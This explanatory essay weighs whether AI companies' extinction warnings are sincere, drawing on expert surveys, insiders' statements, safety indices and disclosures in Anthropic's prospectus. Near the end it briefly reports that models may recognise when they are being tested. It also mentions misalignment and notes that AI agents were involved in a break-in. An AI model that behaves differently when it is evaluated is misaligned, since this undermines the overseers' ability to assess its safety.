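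Some versions of the charge are hard to test. The Mint columnist suggests that Facebook's $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on Facebook users, could count as an investment because the scandal advertised Facebook's power to influence people. If a fine that large is good publicity, it is hard to think of an outcome that would count against the theory.

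### Drawing attention away from present harms

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. Britain's House of Lords similarly said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

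A stronger charge is that the companies benefit from the distraction and encourage it. Kayser-Bril (2026) made this case for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. When tobacco companies faced evidence in 1953 that smoking was harmful, they asked for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have found a new method, shifting attention from proven harms to speculative ones.

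Kayser-Bril's evidence comes mainly from Europe. Official documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In early 2023, politicians negotiating the EU's AI Act were worried about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Two open letters about catastrophic risk followed, one in March calling for a moratorium and the extinction statement in May. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later. He doubts that executives planned this in a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

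He adds that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe, which he takes as a sign of how unusual the AI companies' strategy is. It could also be a sign that frightening people about a product is usually bad for business.

Warnings about catastrophic risk could distract the public or legislators from problems such as biased algorithms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

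One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

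The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested (they had registered 69).

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
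| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

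The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. In the first study, the headlines also raised concern about immediate harms. One explanation is that people who become frightened of one thing AI might do grow warier of AI in general. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* develops this idea. Participants consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

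In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, which favours the critics. This difference may well be a fluke, because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction and did not reappear in the larger third study.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction charge. They can't rule out slower effects, because each participant saw only five headlines, whereas people have been reading about extinction for more than three years. Participants could also rate one danger highly without having to rate another lower.

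Legislators do have to choose, because a committee that spends an afternoon on runaway superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition. Kayser-Bril's argument is about legislators, so Hoes and Gilardi's results mostly don't bear on it. But his evidence is a sequence of events, and von der Leyen may have had other reasons to weaken the AI Act, such as complaints from European businesses about its cost or fear of falling behind the United States and China. A researcher could test the claim by comparing the hearings, amendments and enforcement budgets that legislatures devoted to present harms before and after May 2023. If all three increased because the warnings had made AI as a whole a more urgent subject, the charge would be wrong about legislators too.

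### Rules that keep rivals out

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing AI as a mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine and admitting that he was afraid of it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering as part of a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture. He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

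The economics behind this accusation are sound. Many of the costs of obeying a safety law, such as lawyers, auditors and a testing team, are about the same for small and large companies. If they came to $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The large developer might support such a law purely for its effect on competitors. A law that let only a few licensed companies build powerful models would help it even more.

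Some of the best evidence for the charge dates from February 2015, ten months before Altman started OpenAI, when he wrote that governments should regulate superhuman AI and that, ideally, "regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this in Astral Codex Ten as proof that Altman was worried before he had a company. The passage also suggests that Altman hoped from the start for rules that would favour some developers over others, and founders of AI companies usually think of themselves as the good guys.

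Amodei's pacing plan gives critics another argument. Competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products resemble a cartel, which is why he wanted an exemption from antitrust law. A slower race could save the leading companies a great deal of money, and a limit that applied to everyone could make them harder to overtake. But a limit that applied only at the frontier would restrain the leaders and let everybody else catch up, so the details of the rules matter more here than the motives of whoever proposed them.

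Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had backed a California law, SB 53, which exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also pointed out that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had little to gain from hurting them. Sacks was himself an investor in technology companies, so a listener who discounts Clark's fear because of his financial interests should discount Sacks's scepticism too.

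There is also evidence that technology executives expect fear of AI to bring unwelcome laws. Lovely cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which says Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. An executive who expected the fear to produce favourable rules would have encouraged Musk. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill on AI safety, though we would need a fuller record of their lobbying to know what rules they wanted.

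Regulatory capture doesn't require anyone to lie. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that two groups had reason to support bans on Sunday alcohol sales: Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who could sell more when the shops were shut. An AI company can be in both positions, sincerely afraid of the technology and aware that strict rules would benefit it.

### What the speakers said before they had companies

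Alexander considers all three charges "clearly false". His most distinctive argument is that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had anything to sell.

Musk said in 2014 that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He had no AI company at the time, although he had invested in DeepMind, by his own account to keep an eye on its progress. After one of the first large conferences on AI safety, in Puerto Rico, he agreed to donate $10 million to the cause. In a February 2015 post, Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

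Amodei's record goes back further. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a discussion of the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had been warning about them for years. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI, he said he hoped that the organisations developing AI would cooperate as their number grew. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI developers to prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

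These statements are strong evidence that the fear did not begin as marketing. An unemployed person has no company to promote, and in 2013 hardly anyone could have predicted that talking about superintelligence would become profitable. The evidence is somewhat weaker for Altman, who was helping to found OpenAI within months of his post. Lovely still thinks the founders' statements from a decade ago are probably close to what they believed then.

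Someone's early belief in the danger doesn't show why they are speaking about it now. They may have stopped believing in it but keep repeating the warning because it has become useful, or they may still believe in it but mention it only when doing so helps them. A commenter on Lovely's article thought Altman's behaviour fitted someone who had hyped the danger to win support for OpenAI, then played it down once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely accepted that this could have happened, though he guessed Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015.

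The early record also doesn't rule out knowledge bias. If Amodei picked up a mistaken view of superintelligence from his friends in 2013, he could have held it sincerely ever since.

### Messages that were not for the public

Private messages should be better evidence of belief than public statements, because the writer isn't trying to influence customers or lawmakers. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused its leaders of betraying its charitable mission, made many such messages public.

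In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google developed it first. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk and Altman that they wanted to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled a human-level AI. They objected to giving Musk so much control over the company that he might become that dictator.

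The first message reveals less than it seems to, because Altman was courting Musk, a very rich man who had been saying publicly that AI frightened him. Altman therefore had an obvious reason to sound frightened too. Musk alleges in his lawsuit that Altman exploited his concern about existential danger to win his money and support. Listeners who suspect reporting bias should ask what the writer of even a private email wanted from the recipient.

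Brockman and Sutskever were telling Musk something he would not want to hear, which makes their fear more convincing. But they were also negotiating over who would run the company, and the danger of dictatorship was a good argument for their side. In his private notes from 2017, Brockman asked what would get him to a billion dollars. This suggests that he cared about money, but he could also have been afraid of AI.

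Lovely also asked an employee of one of the companies whether the founders took the risk of extinction seriously. The employee, who claimed to have discussed it privately with nearly everyone relevant, replied, "Usually it's quite a genuine concern." This is hearsay from an anonymous insider, but it matches Lovely's experience of reporting on the industry.

### Staff who gave up money

Some former employees have sent costly signals of their own. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him about $2 million in equity. OpenAI later said it would not take the equity back, but he did not know that when he refused. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at around 80%, according to Alexander. Jacob Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions when he left Anthropic, about ten weeks before it listed.

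People who gave up shares in AI companies to issue warnings could have kept quiet and collected the shares if they thought the danger was imaginary. Big Technology points out that critics of AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. These rewards offset some of the sacrifice, but they would have to be very large to offset all of it.

A resignation is direct evidence only about the person who resigns. If sincere believers tend to leave, the people who stay may be less sincere, and they include the executives who sign the warnings. Coxon also vouched for his former colleagues. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Hubinger, who had kept his job, agreed: "We really do earnestly believe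 AI could kill all humans!"

Other insiders have given similar accounts. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the danger. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented.

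Worried people may also be more likely to join these companies. Suppose that 20% of AI researchers are very worried about extinction, and that they are four times as likely as other researchers to take a job at a company known for its interest in safety. Half of that company's researchers will then be very worried on their first day, before they have seen anything secret. Their agreement is still evidence that the company's warnings are sincere, but it is poor evidence that working there has taught them something alarming.

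### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander also argues that AI experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried as those inside. He mentions Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and have both become campaigners. Bengio is the better example, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. Alexander relies mainly on a survey, because three famous people can't represent a field.

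AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, published that survey in September 2026, though researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake. Three versions of one question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,489 who answered, the average was 18%, and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%.

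The break-in at Hugging Face and the resignations of 2026 came too late to influence these answers, but the developers' warnings of 2023 could have done so. However, AI Impacts has been running such surveys since 2016, and Hoes and Gilardi cite an early result, from before Anthropic existed, in which the median researcher already gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, most of them academics. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two opinions are compatible, since someone can think a danger deserves attention and also that other people exaggerate it.

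*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Given a list of harms, researchers and the British public most often chose the same three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public.

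| Survey | What researchers had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Estimate the probability of extinction or a comparable loss of human power | 51% said at least 10% |
| Field | Agree or disagree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Field | Agree or disagree that catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% agreed |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Name the one thing that worried them most | 3% named existential risk |

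The same person could be counted in the reported share in every row except the last. For example, a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10%, find most talk about it overblown, and be angriest about deepfakes. Her answers would support both AI Impacts' finding that experts fear extinction and O'Donovan and colleagues' finding that they don't.

Each question format has its own bias. Asking for a probability makes even people who never think about extinction consider it, and someone with no real idea may write 10% because it sounds small but serious. Agreeing that researchers "should be concerned" commits a person to very little. When an open question allows only one answer, people have to choose between extinction and every other problem, and they tend to mention what they have seen recently.

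AI Impacts' own respondents showed the same pattern when the format changed. When they considered scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% found the spread of false information substantially or extremely concerning, but only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Differences in who answered therefore can't fully explain the differences between the surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found a similar effect. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when experts chose their three main concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity.

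Smaller changes in wording also affect researchers' answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported AI Impacts' previous survey, of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. When researchers instead divided 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, 38% gave at least 10% to the extremely bad outcomes.

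The median answer to the general question then doubled, from 5% to 10%, between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. This may not reflect a large change in opinion, because respondents tend to give round numbers, and the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few of them change their answers.

Splitting a fear into several categories can also make it look rarer than it is. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%) separately from existential risk. If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, 12% of researchers, still a small minority, named existential risk or one of these related worries.

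O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future. The objection is fair, because expertise in training models doesn't make anyone good at predicting civilisation's fate. Their own results also raise a problem for AI Impacts, since a person who truly believed there was a one in ten chance of everyone dying might be expected to mention it when asked about their greatest worry. Some of those who answered 10% therefore probably don't hold that view firmly.

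All these surveys had response rates of about 10% or less, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. Field recruited most of his safety researchers from a fellowship in which he took part, and they were far more worried than his other participants. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments, since the people least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least concerned. But worried people are more likely to seek those ideas out. When he gave participants short articles about the danger, their opinions hardly changed, which is difficult to explain if ignorance was the main reason for scepticism.

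The surveys support Alexander's point that many people who understand AI and don't run AI companies think it might cause a catastrophe, so an executive could believe this without a financial motive. But he goes too far in saying that outsiders are *just as* concerned. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers a single decade, while AI Impacts' main question set no such deadline. When researchers were asked in 2024 about the best global pace for AI over the next five years, 34% wanted it faster, 34% slower and 29% unchanged.

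Outside opinion may have moved closer to the companies' view since then. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two results aren't directly comparable, because frontier development is only a small part of AI, and a researcher might want to slow it down but still want faster progress in medicine.

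If commercial interest produced the fear, people who work in industry should be more afraid than academics. Two surveys offer slight evidence of the opposite. Field's industry group was slightly more inclined than academics to think the risks overstated, though it had only 18 members. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say the public worries too much. Neither survey separated out staff at frontier developers, and AI Impacts acknowledges that its own sample probably contains too few of them, because those developers now publish less. Nobody has measured whether people inside those companies are more worried than comparable people outside.

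Experts can disagree about extinction without either side acting in bad faith. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their views about what causes what. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current state of the technology and agreed that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

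### A warning that is meant and still sells

Coxon insisted in his resignation post that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that a warning can be both alarmist and a form of advertising. He argues that the fears of Coxon, Amodei and others are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", because an industry that needs so much capital must be selling something extraordinarily powerful.

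Serazio's claim is about what happens when investors hear the warnings, so it differs from the charge that the warnings are a trick. Most of the replies to that charge, such as Amodei's discussions in 2013 and Coxon's lost shares, don't affect Serazio's claim because they are evidence about what the speakers believe. The claim also doesn't require anyone to choose a warning for its commercial effect, as a strategic speaker would.

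Frightening warnings and large investments could go together even if every founder were sincere, because investors may favor founders who give such warnings. Imagine ten founders who start AI companies with different beliefs. Some expect a modestly useful tool, others expect a technology that could transform or destroy the world, and all of them say what they believe. If investors prefer the second story, most of the companies that grow large will have leaders who sincerely tell it. An observer might then wrongly conclude that the leaders invented the fear to get the money.

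An experiment could test whether investors do prefer that story. Researchers could show professional investors the same description of a company, add a sincere-sounding warning about extinction for a random half, and ask all of them what the company is worth. If the warning lowered their valuations, Serazio would be wrong about its effect, whether or not the speaker was sincere. The effect might also depend on the danger described. A company's leaders could sincerely worry both that their model might take over the internet and that it invents legal precedents, yet find that only the first warning attracted investment, because it made the model sound powerful rather than defective.

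## What safety documents leave out, and how readers take it

A developer that warns of catastrophe also publishes safety frameworks, system cards and, if it wants public shareholders, a prospectus. Readers can check whether the danger in the chief executive's essays appears in those documents too. When it doesn't, some of them reason as follows:

1. A developer that believed its warnings would address the danger in its safety documents.
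2. Some developers' safety documents don't address it.
3. Those developers therefore don't believe their warnings, or they believe them and aren't prepared.

Strictly, the two premises support only the first half of the conclusion, that the developers don't believe their warnings. To include unpreparedness as well, the first premise has to be weakened to the claim that a developer would address the danger if it believed its warnings *and had prepared for the danger*. The weaker premise is easier to accept, but a reader then can't tell from the omission whether belief or preparation is missing.

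David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, welcomed the chief executives' gestures towards a slowdown but complained that they still weren't telling people "how urgent the risk is and how unprepared they are", as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic's prospectus plays down existential risk, mentioning it only in the passive voice. Both think the developers are more worried than they admit, not that they have invented the danger.

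One reader sees a prospectus that barely mentions extinction and decides that the essays were insincere, while another decides that the essays were honest and the prospectus was evasive. Both readers can see that Anthropic speaks differently to different people, but to know which version is closer to its leaders' beliefs, they need other evidence, such as private remarks or what the leaders said before they had a company.

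Whether the first premise holds depends on the document. A system card describes one model. Evan Hubinger fears future systems but thinks today's pose little risk, so a card for a current model could leave out human extinction without contradicting him. A safety framework covers models that the developer hasn't built yet, so omitting extinction there is harder to excuse. The documents also differ in authorship, since Amodei can publish an essay by himself, while engineers, managers and lawyers all contribute to a system card.

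The second premise is weakest for the developers that warn the most. Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about catastrophic risk than most of their competitors. Mistral publishes very little, but the Future of Life Institute reports that its leaders consistently downplay the danger, so they have given no warning that its documents could contradict. The argument is strongest against xAI. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation for years, yet the institute found no evidence that his company had a meaningful safety team or was engaging with existential safety.

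### Kinds of omission

The most obvious omission is releasing a model without a safety document. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish a card until late August. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying that the model wasn't at the frontier and didn't need one. That may well have been true, but it also meant that OpenAI was deciding for itself which of its models its promises covered.

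Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, three weeks after opening the model to the public on 25 March in a release it described as experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Users could still learn from the card, but people outside the company couldn't use it to raise objections before the release.

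A developer can also drop a danger that its safety documents used to cover. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework and removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks against thresholds, saying it would handle the problem through its rules for users and by investigating abuse. Readers could see the change by comparing the two versions, but those who opened only the new one had nothing to prompt them to notice it, which is how omission neglect works.

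Some safety documents give conclusions without showing how the developer reached them. In the April 2025 model card for Llama 4, Meta concluded that the model did not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. It described its tests in general terms but did not publish the tasks, the scores or the result that would have changed its conclusion, so readers have to decide whether to trust the conclusion without being able to check it.

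An outside evaluator could check such a conclusion for readers, so it matters when the evaluator doesn't get access. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* relays a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government spokesperson replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic, which doesn't contradict the report or explain why the institute didn't receive this model.

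The omission most relevant to the warnings is a plan for the worst case. Three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, have no published safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity". American developers have frameworks and write about monitoring a model's reasoning and studying its inner workings, but the reviewers objected that detecting a dangerous model doesn't prevent it from doing harm. Readers usually can't tell whether a developer has no plan or is keeping one secret, but Hubinger has said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

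Finally, a company can report an incident late. In a case involving OpenAI, an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

The delay of at least a month between June and August is evidence about OpenAI's preparedness. A company that takes that long to find out what its systems have done isn't watching them closely enough, however sincerely it fears them. Its candour is better judged by the delay from August to 10 September, which lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Ten days might be enough to confirm what had happened and find the right officials. Forty would be hard to justify when the affected party was a government that might have wanted to secure its systems.

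When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, it did not yet know about Medicare, so the omission wasn't concealment. Readers couldn't have known the disclosure was incomplete, and the most an honest company could have told them was that it was still looking.

### Measuring the gaps

Individual cases can mislead because critics choose them. Several groups have instead scored many companies against the same list of questions.

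The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have run since 2023, has the broadest list. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), for the first round the team defined 100 indicators, scored 10 companies using public information, and let the companies dispute their scores before publication. In 2024, 14 companies prepared their own reports, and some disclosed previously unpublished information.

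The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index covered 13 companies, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added new indicators, made several old ones stricter, and scored four companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. The two averages alone therefore don't show how much less the companies were disclosing.

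In Stanford University's index (2025), the companies fell into three groups, which averaged roughly 75, 35 and 15 points. IBM, which is not known for warning about extinction, came first. The index also covers training data and economic impact, so a company can lose many points for not disclosing where it got its text, which has little to do with whether it fears a catastrophe. Although a low score is good evidence that a company is generally secretive, it is poor evidence that its warnings about catastrophe are insincere.

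The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is closer to the subject. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven reviewers, including Krueger and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows each company's overall score and its results in the three areas most relevant here, all taken from the institute's scorecard. An overall score of 4 is an A and 0 is an F.

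| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- |
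| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D- |

All nine companies scored higher on sharing information than on existential safety. Anthropic got a B+ for the first and a D+ for the second. If the reviewers are right, its main problem is that its preparations for the worst case are thin, not that it hides them. It publishes a good deal, including enough to show how thin they are. This supports the charge that Anthropic is unprepared much better than the charge that it is insincere.

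There are reasons to be cautious about the grades, though. The institute campaigns on AI risk and chose the reviewers, who probably consider existential safety important. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven disagreed. The reviewers also relied largely on public evidence, so they would have had to give a company with an excellent secret plan roughly the same grade as one with no plan.

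The institute tried to fill such gaps with a questionnaire. Five leading companies answered it for the first time in the previous edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). In 2026, five of the nine companies answered, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026).

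Those four also scored lowest. Perhaps companies with little to report saw no point in replying, as unravelling would predict, or they scored badly because the reviewers had less information about them. The second effect can't be very large in every case, since Z.ai replied and scored 0.88, while Alibaba didn't and scored 0.87.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified a capability level at which it would pause development.

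System cards have similar gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined 30 AI agents, the kind of product that broke into Hugging Face, and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them.

This evidence shows that a modified form of the second premise is true. The leading developers' documents usually discuss catastrophic risk at length but leave out commitments, such as a numerical limit or a point at which the company would stop. An insincere company would prefer such a document, but so would a sincere one that doesn't yet know where the limit should be, or that worries about restricting itself while its competitors remain unrestricted.

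### What companies tell investors

Annual reports and prospectuses have a narrower audience and stricter rules than chief executives' essays. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked which AI risks the world's largest listed companies acknowledge in public. They took the 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and looked for any statement that recognised one of 24 AI risks. A language model made the first classification, and people reviewed it.

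Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. That may be reasonable for a mining company, so the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, are more informative. They acknowledged about eight risks on average. Eleven mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment, meaning an AI system that acts against the goals of its designers or users.

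Saeri and colleagues compared these acknowledgements with 272 experts' judgements of how severe each risk was. They found no clear relationship across all 100 companies (correlation −0.16, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). The interval is wide because they compared only 24 risks, so a modest relationship in either direction is still possible. The risks that experts rated most severe included weapons and cyberattacks, which 35% of companies acknowledged; dangerous capabilities, which 4% acknowledged; and competitive dynamics (the danger that developers racing each other will neglect safety), which none acknowledged.

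One possible reason is that companies can already be sued over discrimination, fraud and privacy, which were among the five risks they acknowledged most often, and their lawyers know how to write about them. Nobody has yet sued over a misaligned superintelligence. Companies may also be reluctant to mention risks they would be blamed for, such as a reckless race, and more willing to mention cyberattacks, which they usually describe as something criminals might do with their products.

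Of the 100 largest companies, 71 had documents that described at least some action to reduce AI risk, but only 68 acknowledged any risk. At least three companies therefore reported measures without acknowledging a risk. Few companies described their measures in enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to match them to particular risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the sample, because neither had listed its shares. The searches took place in January and February 2026, before that summer's break-ins, and the companies might write differently now.

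Anthropic's prospectus has been public since 26 October, and an omission from it can be illegal. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company's registration statement leaves out a material fact that it had to include or that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company is liable even if it acted in good faith, but directors and banks can defend themselves by proving they investigated properly.

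Listing extinction as a risk factor is weak evidence that Anthropic's executives fear it, because leaving out a risk can be expensive and adding one costs nearly nothing. Leaving extinction out after years of public warnings would have been more revealing.

The State of AI had predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophe in terms of legal liability, regulation and damage to reputation, because securities law is written as if losing money were the worst outcome. The prediction was about half right. Anthropic did name existential risk explicitly, and said that its efforts to reduce it might fail. But many of the passages the Associated Press quoted end with the effect on the business. For example, Anthropic says that a serious incident at any developer could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which "could adversely affect our business".

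Some of the drier passages are franker about the company's preparedness than anything in the 2023 extinction statement. Anthropic told investors that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another passage, which warns that the company may not discover some of a model's abilities until after releasing it. The draft that Reuters saw in September also conceded that models may recognise when someone is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

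In that draft, Anthropic described safety work as expensive and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff, but gave no figure for what it spent on safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Earlier the same month, it had said elsewhere that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. The company could evidently measure its effort, but one week's share of computing power isn't a budget, and a lawyer might sensibly have kept such a rough number out of a document that people can sue over.

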